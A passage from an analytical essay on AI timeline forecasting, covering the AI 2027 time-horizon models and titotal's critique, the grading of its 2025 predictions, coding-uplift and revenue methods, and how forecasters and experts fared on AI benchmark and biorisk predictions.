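| 18 | 4 hours | 7 hours |
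| 24 | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 36 | 64 hours | 5 working years |
| 44 | 219 hours | 9 million working years |

The 45-month limit doesn't depend on the starting horizon. Halving the starting horizon delays Lifland's ten-year horizon by less than a month on the accelerating curve, compared with 4.5 months on the steady curve. On the accelerating curve, no error in the starting horizon could cause a delay of more than about eight months.

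The shrink factor matters much more. Reaching Lifland's required horizon takes 37 months if each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, 51 months if it takes 5% less, and 28 months if it takes 15% less. Yet the April model used a single value for the shrink factor, while allowing for uncertainty in the doubling time and the required horizon.

Forecasters would also have to wait a long time for new measurements to show which curve is right. After nine months the two differ by only 8%, far less than the error in a typical horizon estimate. They don't differ by a factor of two until about 19 months, when the 80% horizons would be roughly five and nine hours. Since 50% horizons have been about five times as long, by then they would exceed 16 hours on both curves, which is more than METR's original suite could measure reliably.

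### titotal's criticism

In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal examined the model and its code in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. titotal worked out the formula for the accelerating curve, which the original write-up didn't include, and showed that it reaches infinity at a date that depends only on the first doubling time and the shrink factor. After that date, the formula produces complex numbers. Even with a starting horizon of a nanosecond and a required horizon of a trillion years, the curve would predict a superhuman coder before the end of 2029.

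Reddit user mambo-12345 had tried something similar by running the simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. This adds about 36 doublings, or more than 13 years of steady growth. The most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, but the median moved to 2035. Both results make sense because the arrival date would hardly have changed in the accelerating runs but would have moved many years later in the others.

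titotal accepted that a curve can be useful over a short period even if it eventually breaks down, but wanted a good reason to choose this one. Lifland and Jurkovic had argued that going from one-month to two-month tasks seems easier for people than going from one day to two. titotal doubted that this was true of AI, which learns from examples, because people have written far more tutorials for short tasks than for long ones. They had also pointed to the faster growth since 2024. titotal replied that this could equally be a new steady rate or a temporary boost, and that even real acceleration wouldn't imply this particular curve.

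Another test was to run the model backwards. With Jurkovic's median values, the accelerating curve didn't match METR's historical data. The model also implied that help from AI made AI progress well over 50% faster in 2025 than in 2022, while Jurkovic estimated that AI had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3% to 30%.

titotal then fitted two accelerating curves to METR's 11 data points. Each had three adjustable parameters, and they matched the data almost equally well. One reached an infinite horizon by 2030, when the other had reached only a few months. titotal also compared six curves, including the slower of these two, each with a plausible story about which data to trust. They gave dates for a superhuman coder ranging from less than a year away to never. In titotal's view, so few points can't support a model with six or more parameters.

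The other method did little to resolve this objection. Its write-up showed a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, but the code used dates the forecasters had chosen themselves. Lifland said the fitted curve had informed those choices, though Jurkovic's most likely date was well outside the curve's range.

### What the authors conceded and changed

Lifland had already revised the model in May 2025, mostly in response to another reader, Peter Johnson. The revision moved the median from the time-horizon method from August 2027 to February 2029. According to Lifland and Jurkovic's page, properly accounting for diminishing returns to research added 13 months. Making acceleration less likely at short horizons and more likely at long ones added five months, and allowing for uncertainty in the shrink factor added one.

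titotal's backward test exposed a further mistake. The code made AI's help with research grow too quickly, so halfway to a superhuman coder it multiplied the speed of progress on algorithms by about 3.1 instead of the intended 1.9. Correcting this moved the median by another nine months, to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

The median had therefore moved by 27 months without any new measurement of AI capability. The spread of a model's simulations can't account for unnoticed mistakes in its code or equations, though forecasters often treat that spread as the model's uncertainty. M in the weighting rule was larger than it appeared from the model's output.

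The authors also withdrew an argument that the shrinking delay between finishing and releasing models was evidence of acceleration. titotal had pointed out that it implied the opposite, because a shrinking delay makes progress look faster by release date than it was. The authors also acknowledged that a widely shared chart of the scenario's time horizons hadn't come from the model, and later found a bug in its curve that exaggerated growth in 2025.

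Lifland and Jurkovic kept the accelerating curve and said they should have given it a probability above 45%. One reason is that an AI better than people at coding tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. If such an AI is possible with finite effective compute, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. titotal found an infinite horizon unreasonable, and Lifland and Jurkovic had been unsure of it in April. METR's measure depends on how often an AI succeeds at tasks, so an AI could outperform every human and still fail too often on very long tasks to have an infinite horizon.

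The forecasters' other reason is that longer tasks depend more on general skills. Getting from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes specialised knowledge, whereas getting from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly takes planning, breaking work into parts and correcting mistakes. These skills apply to many kinds of project, so an AI that improves at them should improve at many long tasks together.

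Both arguments support acceleration at some point, but neither establishes when it should start. Lifland guessed that it would become substantial once tasks took weeks or months, and he thought the model's curve was too aggressive at short horizons. Lifland and his coauthors agreed that METR's recent data was weak evidence of acceleration. They relied mainly on a structural argument about the future, and used the precedent to set the starting point and initial speed.

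They also defended the model against the nanosecond test. If doublings get easier because AI is more capable, a forecaster who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. Halving the horizon would then lengthen the first doubling from 4.5 months to five and delay the final date by five months.

This is a good answer to the extreme case, but a more ordinary correction would still be a problem for a forecaster. Suppose METR discovered that it had overstated every model's horizon by a factor of two. The measured doubling time would still be 4.5 months, so the forecaster would have no new evidence for raising it to five. If they kept it at 4.5, as the original code did, the correction would barely change the date on the accelerating curve.

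### Grading the scenario's predictions for 2025

Since the scenario included specific numbers, its authors could check them long before anyone built a superhuman coder. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, published *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, which gave each prediction a pace. A pace of 1 means events kept up with the scenario, and 0.5 means they moved half as fast.

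Seven of the 15 quantitative predictions were about computing power. To stop those seven from dominating the result, the group averaged the predictions within each category and then combined the categories. This gave a pace of 58% to 66%, which the group summarised as roughly 65%. Giving every prediction equal weight would have produced a mean of 75% or a median of 84%.

The results varied widely between measures:

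| Measure | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified | Rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| 80% time horizon, against the model's own trajectory | Pace of 1 | 1.04 |
| 80% time horizon, against the published chart | Pace of 1 | 0.66 |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Highest valuation of an AI company | $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI reached it by October |
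| AI's effect on the speed of AI research | Growing speed-up during 2025 | Year-end estimate close to the original starting value |

Both time-horizon results use the same measurements. The pace of 1.04 is relative to a typical run of the April model in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, as in the scenario, and the pace of 0.66 is relative to the faulty chart. Anyone following the public chart would have concluded that progress was disappointing, even though the model's own forecast was almost exactly right.

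But a good result for 2025 is only weak evidence about acceleration, because the steady and accelerating curves were still almost the same at the end of that year. The grade mainly tested the 4.5-month doubling time. The model's trajectory reaches an 80% horizon of about three working weeks by the end of 2026. METR's result in May 2026 was three hours and six minutes. To reach three working weeks by December, the horizon would have to double about every 45 days.

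The poor result for research speed has a different cause. Much of the shortfall came from a starting value that was too high, not from slow growth during 2025. AI 2027 relied on judgment for that value because there was no reliable measurement of how much AI was helping. METR later ran a randomised trial of early-2025 tools, in which open-source developers took longer to finish tasks when they were allowed to use AI. The AI 2027 team has since lowered its estimate for early 2025, and its estimate for the end of the year is close to what it had originally assumed for the beginning.

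If events continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The AI Futures Project expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, and accounting for this moved the dates to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The scenario's superhuman coder arrives 23 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would take 35 months and arrive around March 2028, close to Kokotajlo's median at the time and well before Lifland's. So a pace below 1 doesn't mean that either forecast was too early. But this calculation assumes that the later, faster part of the scenario will slip by the same proportion as 2025 did.

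By August 2026 the group put the pace at 70% to 90%, and Kokotajlo used 75%. The two gradings aren't directly comparable because the later one dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025. SWE-bench Verified had been one of the scenario's worst misses, so removing it would have raised the average on its own. The group did both gradings itself but published the individual estimates for others to check.

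### The new model and the revision of early 2026

In December 2025 the group replaced both original methods with a single model that forecasts the automated-coder milestone, when a company would rather lose its software engineers than its coding AI. The new model measures progress in effective compute instead of calendar time and represents research automation in more detail.

The new model's forecast still depends heavily on the shape of the time-horizon curve. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that changing one parameter, which controls whether successive doublings get easier, could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The note also criticizes the model for having 33 parameters, compared with eight in METR's alternative. A simpler model is easier to check, but a forecaster who assumes steady doublings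 has still chosen a shape for the curve, and leaving out a parameter doesn't remove the uncertainty about it.

The authors moved their forecasts later during 2025, then earlier in the first quarter of 2026. In that quarter, Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo and colleagues list their reasons but don't say how much each contributed.

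A rough calculation suggests that most of Kokotajlo's change came from estimating a faster current trend. The longest 80% horizon METR had measured by April was 1.5 hours. Under his old assumptions, an automated coder needed a horizon of three working years, which is about 12 doublings longer and would take 66 months at 5.5 months per doubling. Cutting the doubling time to four months saves 18 months, and cutting the required horizon to one working year saves another six.

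If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the total time falls by about 13 months, and the new doubling time accounts for 11 of them. The split changes slightly if the requirement is cut first. Across these versions, the doubling time accounts for roughly two-thirds to five-sixths of the change.

Even the new doubling time was partly a judgment. The authors relied on METR's new results and further analysis of older data, but each still had to decide how much weight to give the recent trend. The lower requirement was more subjective, since it came from Kokotajlo's impression of Claude Opus 4.6. METR's tests hadn't shown what horizon a company would need before it could do without its engineers.

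The update also mentions researchers at AI companies who expected automated research even sooner and stood by their predictions. It gives these claims a little weight, because if nobody inside the companies thought automation was possible by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it. This is a cautious way to use something close to a planning schedule, since the update does not adopt the researchers' dates.

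### Coding uplift and revenue as alternative anchors

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two ways to estimate when an automated coder would arrive, because it saw serious weaknesses in relying on time horizons. Nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and people who disagree about acceleration can get very different dates from the same data.

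The group's preferred alternative uses *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no effect, so the simplest version of the method extrapolates the growth of uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that gives spring 2028, close to his April forecast.

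This method's results depend strongly on its starting measurement, unlike those of the accelerating time-horizon curve. The table changes only the current uplift and keeps Kokotajlo's other two estimates fixed.

| Current uplift | Basis | Doublings needed | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of a METR study | 8.9 | Spring 2030 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's estimate | 4.2 | Spring 2028 |
| 4 | Survey of Anthropic staff, April 2026 | 2.7 | Autumn 2027 |

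Uplift is hard to measure. METR thought its study's range of 1.04 to 1.2 was too low, because developers who found AI most useful were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff, by contrast, may overestimate how much their own company's tools help them.

The growth rate is uncertain too. The uplift reported in Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which would mean that uplift minus 1 had doubled about every two months. But the first figure came from 30 of the heaviest users of the company's coding tool. The group lengthened the estimate to 3.5 months because the latest model, Claude Mythos Preview, was above Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought growth had been slower. A constant bias in the surveys would have limited effect on the estimated doubling time, but a bias that grew as staff became more enthusiastic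 would make progress look faster than it was.

The remaining method extrapolates the relationship between AI capability and revenue. So far, the leading developer's annualised revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index. The forecaster guesses how much revenue a company would have when it developed an automated coder, then estimates when its models would be capable enough to earn that much. Revenue is easier to observe than uplift, but it also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company uses to serve customers.

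All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. He hadn't calculated the answers before choosing the values. But the methods use the same model of how effective compute will grow, and the same people chose the inputs. If the methods' errors had a correlation of 0.6, the three would contain about as much information as 1.4 independent estimates. The authors acknowledge they might have favoured values that confirmed their existing views, and Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before choosing his.

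Lifland and Brendan Halstead still adjust the model's output by judgment. Lifland moves his forecast later to allow for unknown mistakes and possible shortages of training data. He made a similar adjustment in 2025, when his preferred method gave December 2028 and he chose 2030, and he now thinks 2030 looks more accurate. Halstead thought the new model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 was too high, and lowered it to 60%.

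The August update also clarified that the group's dates now assume AI develops as fast as technically possible, with no government action to slow it down. Previously, only some authors had assumed this. The shared assumption makes the forecasts easier to compare with technical trends but harder to score, because if an automated coder arrives later than forecast, analysts will have to work out whether the model was wrong or someone slowed development down.

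## Forecasts of what AI systems would be able to do

It is too early to judge forecasts of the automated coder. But forecasters have also predicted scores on AI benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), usually a few years ahead at most, and many of those predictions have resolved. The resolved predictions are the most direct check on whether people give recent progress too little weight.

In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, asked professional forecasters to predict AI systems' scores on two difficult benchmarks, MATH (competition problems) and MMLU (multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects). AI improved much faster than they expected. He ran another contest for 2023, and according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), the forecasters underestimated progress again, although by then they had seen how fast scores could rise.

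Accounts of these contests disagree about who did worst. *The AI Risk Spectrum* says that AI experts underestimated progress even more than the forecasters did. Sarma and colleagues report that superforecasters on the prediction platform Hypermind made the largest errors, while the Metaculus community and Steinhardt were the best calibrated. They add that machine learning researchers had improved by the second year but the superforecasters had not.

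### The 2022 tournament

In a larger test, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics from June to October 2022. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities that each group gave to the actual outcomes of four AI questions.

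| AI outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts and the superforecasters both expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off on every question. If the four outcomes were independent, the experts' probabilities would make the actual results about 65 times as likely as the superforecasters' would. But the outcomes share causes, so that ratio overstates the difference. If their average correlation were 0.6, they would count as about 1.4 independent outcomes, and the ratio would be closer to 4.

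The experts' average may also come from very few people. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* counts only five AI experts on another of the tournament's questions, about whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. Those five gave a 9% chance that he would do so by 2030, and the superforecasters gave 1%.

Across all topics, experts answering questions in their own field were about as accurate as superforecasters. They overestimated progress in climate technology by more than superforecasters did, so specialists may simply tend to expect fast progress in what they study, which would have made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology.

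Forecasters in the tournament also answered questions about the causes of AI progress. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares their answers with the values Epoch AI used in its own timeline model. The experts in this comparison include people from outside AI.

| Input | Superforecasters | Experts | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly gain from better algorithms | 1.2- to 1.6-fold | 1.4- to 1.7-fold | 1.6- to 4.5-fold |
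| Yearly growth in spending on training | 6% to 11% | 6% to 20% | 34% to 91% |

Even when multiplied together, each group's highest values give slower growth than Epoch AI's lowest values do. The superforecasters also put current spending at $35 million, against Epoch AI's $60 million. Someone who believed these figures would expect benchmark scores to rise slowly. So part of the error in the benchmark forecasts probably came from underestimating how fast developers were adding computation and improving algorithms.

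### How the tournament's baselines did

The institute also found that individual participants did not beat either naive baseline. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that these medians beat "no change" and no evidence that they beat the trend.

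These scores don't strongly support extrapolating AI trends, because they cover all 38 questions, not just the ones about AI. The institute explains that the baselines did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Predicting no change works very well for such questions, but it must have done very badly on the three AI benchmarks, where scores rose further than either group expected.

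The institute's summary gives no separate score for trend extrapolation on the AI questions. How well it would have done depends on which trend an analyst chose, and in 2022 there were few to choose from. No AI had won an Olympiad medal, so forecasters had almost no trend to extend on that question. Trend extrapolation may well have beaten people on MATH and MMLU, but the combined score can't establish that.

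### The AI Digest survey for 2025

A later survey had a more AI-focused group of forecasters and a shorter horizon. Around the end of 2024, the AI Digest asked people to predict how AI would do by the end of 2025. It recruited most of its 421 respondents through its monthly newsletter and the social network X. According to Epoch AI, which analysed the results, 73% claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

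The table gives the median forecast for five benchmarks. RE-Bench is a set of AI research tasks that the AI 2027 forecasters also used. A score of 1 on it matches a human expert's reference solution. The last column shows the median respondent's predicted gain divided by the actual gain.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | Predicted share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
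| RE-Bench (AI research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 177% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 96% |

The median forecast beat "no change" on all five, though only narrowly on SWE-bench Verified, where it missed by 7 points and "no change" would have missed by 9. This is a much better record than that of the tournament's AI forecasts. The respondents had to look only one year ahead, and they had already seen the rapid progress of 2023 and 2024. They also followed AI closely enough to answer such a survey for fun, so their success is weak evidence about experts in general.

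The starting scores in the table include those of o3, a reasoning model which OpenAI announced in December 2024, after some respondents had already answered. It raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% below the final result among respondents who answered before the announcement, and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards. The 40% forecast was nearly perfect partly because these two errors cancelled out.

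The 24% was also OpenAI's own measurement. Epoch AI's tests of o3 gave at most 18.7%, and the survey used Epoch AI's figures for the final result. Measured consistently, the score rose by 22 points during the year instead of 17. Epoch AI's analyst, who had expected more than 50% and thought 75% reasonable, concluded that he had reacted too strongly to o3. The jump within weeks of the benchmark's publication poorly predicted how fast scores would rise afterwards.

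The other results are approximate too. The RE-Bench figure comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks. Two strong models that nobody had tested, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, might have scored higher. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so its starting and final scores come from rather different tests.

Respondents could also give a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result, and more than 120 did so for each benchmark. These ranges contained the result 70% of the time on Cybench, 87% on SWE-bench Verified, and about 81% on average across the five benchmarks. That is good calibration, although the average comes from only five outcomes.

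People who expected human-level machines by 2030 tended to predict higher scores than the others, but the two groups were about equally accurate, and the small difference could easily have arisen by chance. Accuracy on benchmarks a year ahead therefore gave little reason to prefer either group's long-range forecast. In the 2022 tournament, views about existential risk likewise had almost no correlation with short-run accuracy.

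### Who extended the trend

A few dozen respondents explained their answers, and Epoch AI used these explanations to work out what had gone wrong. The Cybench forecasts come closest to precedent neglect. Many people wrote that the tasks looked very hard, without extending the past scores or saying how the difficulty led to their number. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because they would draw attention to the danger of their models. This second group might have judged the technology correctly and still given a low forecast, because the survey could count only reported scores.

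On RE-Bench, forecasters who predicted scores between 0.9 and 1.2 were the most likely to mention past rates of improvement, and the actual score fell within that range. Those with lower forecasts mostly gave no real reason, and one called the answer a naive guess. Those with higher forecasts argued that developers would train heavily on this kind of task. A few predicted scores above 1.82, the highest average the seven tasks allow. Forecasters who extended past progress still got different answers, and it was often unclear which data they had used.

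The SWE-bench Verified forecasts were too high for a different reason. Some respondents reasoned that benchmark scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve and that these scores, already at 72%, were on the steep part, so they predicted a result close to the likely maximum of about 90%. Others noted that companies advertised their scores on this benchmark and would work hard to raise them. Both groups took their precedents from other benchmarks. A reference class of benchmarks that AI quickly mastered leaves out those where progress slowed near the maximum score.

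Cotra came third in the survey, but she reports on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, a question she answered a week before o3 was announced. A forecaster can therefore do better than almost everyone else while overestimating progress, whereas the 2022 tournament would suggest that forecasters underestimate it.

### A five-year forecast that AI reached within weeks

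The most striking forecasting error comes from LEAP, the institute's monthly panel. In its fourth wave, from 20 November to 20 December 2025, panelists forecast AI performance on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of very difficult programming problems. When researchers introduced the benchmark earlier that year, the best model solved none of the hard problems without outside tools.

The median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert substantially underestimated progress. Later problem sets may be harder, but the institute says the question can no longer resolve below 33%.

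A reader's comment on the institute's article points out that the test was small, with 15 problems. At the time of the survey, the four leading models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. GPT-5.2 later solved five problems. That was five times as many as any single earlier model, but only two of the five had not already been solved by an AI.

With so few problems, luck makes a large difference. A model with a 20% chance of solving each problem would get at least five out of 15 (33%) about one time in six. If several companies test models like that, the chance that at least one reaches 33% is higher. The panellists were forecasting the best score anyone would achieve, so they should have raised their forecasts to allow for luck, even if they judged the typical model perfectly.

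The forecasting error wasn't entirely bad luck. The median forecast for 2026 amounts to about two correct answers out of 15, and the panellists knew that the leading models had together solved three. A company could have reached 20% by combining the strengths of existing models. Some panellists disagreed with the median forecast, and a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030.

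It's harder to say that the panellists neglected the trend, because scores had only gone from zero correct answers to one. Growth from zero is undefined on a logarithmic scale, and on an ordinary scale the slope would depend on a single problem. The panellists could have used the broader record of other benchmarks, where scores had often risen quickly once models began to solve a few of the problems. The same reference class led people to overestimate scores on SWE-bench Verified, but it probably works better for a benchmark at 7%, with almost all of the rise still ahead, than for one at 72%.

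### Forecasts of biological capability

Forecasts about dangerous capabilities are harder to score, because a developer's judgment often decides the outcome. The AI Digest survey asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigned to its models during 2025. The median forecast was a 60% chance that the level for cybersecurity would go from low to medium, and a 65% chance that the level for models' ability to act autonomously would do the same. Both increases happened. The median forecast was only 30% for an increase from medium to high for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but that increase happened too.

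Many respondents argued that a model would struggle to invent a new biological threat. They may have been right, but a model could also meet OpenAI's definition of high risk by giving useful help to someone with basic training. Epoch AI thinks respondents mainly underestimated this kind of help. It notes that a study from the same year found that superforecasters and biology experts made a similar mistake.

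In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters to estimate the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI systems reached certain capabilities, such as matching a leading team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The estimates are for 2028, according to the institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

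Conditional forecasts like these can become outdated even if no one changes their mind. Once a model passes the virology test, an expert who gave 1.5% for that case should use that figure instead of 0.3%. To check for precedent neglect, an analyst would need to know when each expert expected a model to pass, and how well the best models were doing on the test when they made the forecast. The two risk estimates aren't enough, because an expert could give both figures while knowing that a model had already passed.

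A later survey offers a better way to study how people respond to evidence, because it recorded how much weight forecasters thought the evidence deserved before the outcome could influence them. In August 2025 the research group Active Site approached the Forecasting Research Institute about a randomised trial of whether AI helps novices do molecular biology in a laboratory. The institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes how 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts predicted the result and said in advance how different results would change their estimates of biological risk.

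### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

Forecasters sometimes explain their revisions in enough detail for readers to reconstruct how they used a precedent. On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% time horizon METR reported by the end of the year would be 24 hours. She gave 15 hours as her 20th percentile and about 40 hours as her 80th. The best model at the time was Claude Opus 4.5, with a time horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes on METR's older task suite.

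*Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) explains that the long-run trend would have given slightly less than 20 hours, but the forecaster raised her median because progress might have sped up recently. The table projects forward from Claude Opus 4.5's release in November 2025 using each of METR's doubling times.

| Doubling time | Period and task suite | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
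|---|---|---|
| 7 months | Since 2019, original estimate | 18 hours |
| 165 days | Since 2023, older suite | 26 hours |
| 131 days | Since 2023, newer suite | 40 hours |
| 89 days | Since 2024, newer suite | 110 hours |

If Cotra started from the seven-month trend, her January forecast of 24 hours implies a weight of about 0.8 on the faster trend as METR's older suite measured it. The same forecast implies a weight of only 0.4 on the 131-day trend from METR's newer suite. But METR released that suite two weeks after her forecast, so the lower weight doesn't show that she discounted a precedent available to her.

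After Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour result in February, Cotra decided her forecast was much too low and guessed the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it. She treated the 12 hours as a rough estimate because the confidence interval was wide (5.3 to 66 hours), and she also relied on the results for individual tasks. METR's suite had 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. Outside the suite, AI agents had built a web browser and a C compiler, projects that would take a person weeks or months.

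The new measurement explains only part of her revision. Her January forecast implied a doubling about every 174 days, which would have given 6.5 hours by early February. Accepting the 12-hour measurement in full and keeping the same pace would raise her year-end forecast from 24 hours to about 44. Reaching 100 hours also requires a faster pace, with a doubling about every 107 days. That pace is between METR's two newer estimates, so her revised forecast is close to what METR's recent trend would have given.

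On that reading, the jump in one model's score led Cotra both to move her starting point and to trust the faster trend. The score alone was too noisy to justify both changes, since the lower end of its confidence interval was below what her old forecast implied. The long tasks that agents had completed were better evidence, though tasks with very precise instructions suit AI unusually well. Cotra made this distinction herself and said that agents could already handle more than 100 hours of work on some precisely specified tasks.

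The next results favoured Cotra's revised forecast. In May, METR estimated the 50% time horizon of an early Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, the upper limit of what its task suite could measure. Her January pace would have reached only about nine hours by then, and her revised pace about 22. Because the measurement was a lower bound, it is inconsistent with the slower pace but can't confirm the faster one.

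Cotra had another reason to distrust any fixed trend for tasks this long. A one-hour task, such as finding a bug, is difficult to divide among several people, but a month-long software project usually breaks into parts. If AI agents can do two-week tasks consistently and keep good records, some of them might manage much larger projects by handing the parts to others. The measured horizon could then grow very quickly without a comparable gain in ability. She doubted that this would work completely, because dividing a six-month project well enough might take two months.

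In January she also forecast the best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index by extending its trend. The best score was 154 and had been rising by 15.5 points a year, so she predicted 169 for the end of 2026. In September, Epoch AI gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 167, within a point of the trend line for that date. Her time horizon forecast, made the same day, also extended a trend but soon needed a large correction. The index combines dozens of benchmarks, which makes it less sensitive than the time horizon to a few long tasks.

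### Whether Greenblatt updated too much

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has both raised and lowered his forecasts. At the start of 2025 he gave a 25% chance that AI could fully automate AI research and development by the start of 2029, and 50% by the start of 2033. After OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, he lowered these to about 15% and 45%.

Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) reports that very fast progress in 2025 had seemed plausible, perhaps an eight-hour time horizon by August, but GPT-5 reached 2 hours and 17 minutes. The horizon had doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with every 210 days historically. But the data also fitted a single jump when OpenAI released o3, followed by growth at close to the old rate. The post forecasts a doubling time of 170 days for the next two years.

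A reader asked whether Greenblatt was reacting too strongly to one model, GPT-5. OpenAI might have designed it to be cheap to run, in which case its score would understate what the company could build. The objection applies only in part, because Greenblatt's argument concerned the whole year. Even so, his 170-day doubling time soon proved too long. At that rate, the time horizon would have risen from GPT-5's level to 4.8 hours in early February 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 had already reached 4.8 hours in November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 then scored about 12 hours.

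He had also given a 25% chance that AI would do month-long tasks at 80% reliability by the start of 2028. He calculated that this would require the length of tasks AI could do to double every 96 days. Five months later, METR reported a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024, faster than the pace he had thought unlikely. The measured pace had increased because of three months of new models and a new task suite.

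By spring 2026 he had nearly doubled his estimate for the end of 2028, to roughly 26%. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026; SWE means software engineering), he says that several models in a row had beaten his expectations. He had expected some variation and didn't think the first two, Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2, justified much of a change. Claude Opus 4.6 then did better than he expected even after he had taken those results into account.

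Greenblatt had also tested the models himself. On software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, an AI can write its own tests and keep correcting its work until it passes them, so mistakes delay the project but don't ruin it. He found that AI agents could complete many months of such work, and he put their 50% horizon at somewhere between a month and several years. He had expected horizons on these tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's suite, and now thought they were about 20 times as long.

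Other evidence from the same period suggested slower progress. AI agents still showed poor judgment about which ideas to pursue, and Greenblatt thought this judgment was improving much more slowly than their general ability to carry out tasks. On an AI research task that others had already optimised, an agent made as much progress as a strong professional would in between a few days and just over a week. Most AI research is expensive to check or needs good judgment, so excellent performance on easily checked software would speed it up only moderately. Greenblatt also warned that his estimates were unstable and had moved later within a week of further thought.

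His forecast therefore went from 25% to 15% and back to 26%. That looks like overreaction to GPT-5, and there is an exact way to examine it. Let p be the probability someone gives to an event. Its uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero once the outcome is known. If a forecaster updates correctly from p₀ to p₁, then on average

(p₁ − p₀)² = p₀(1 − p₀) − p₁(1 − p₁)

The left side of the equation measures how far the forecast moved, and the right side measures how much the new information reduced uncertainty. The equation follows from the rule that good forecasters can't predict their own revisions. Over many forecasts, someone who overreacts to new information will revise by more than the fall in uncertainty justifies.

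Greenblatt changed his forecast twice, by 10 and 11 percentage points, and the squares of those changes add up to 0.022. His uncertainty rose slightly, from 0.188 to 0.192. Overreaction would produce this kind of movement without any gain in certainty, but a correct forecaster will also move this way quite often, when one piece of news happens to offset another.

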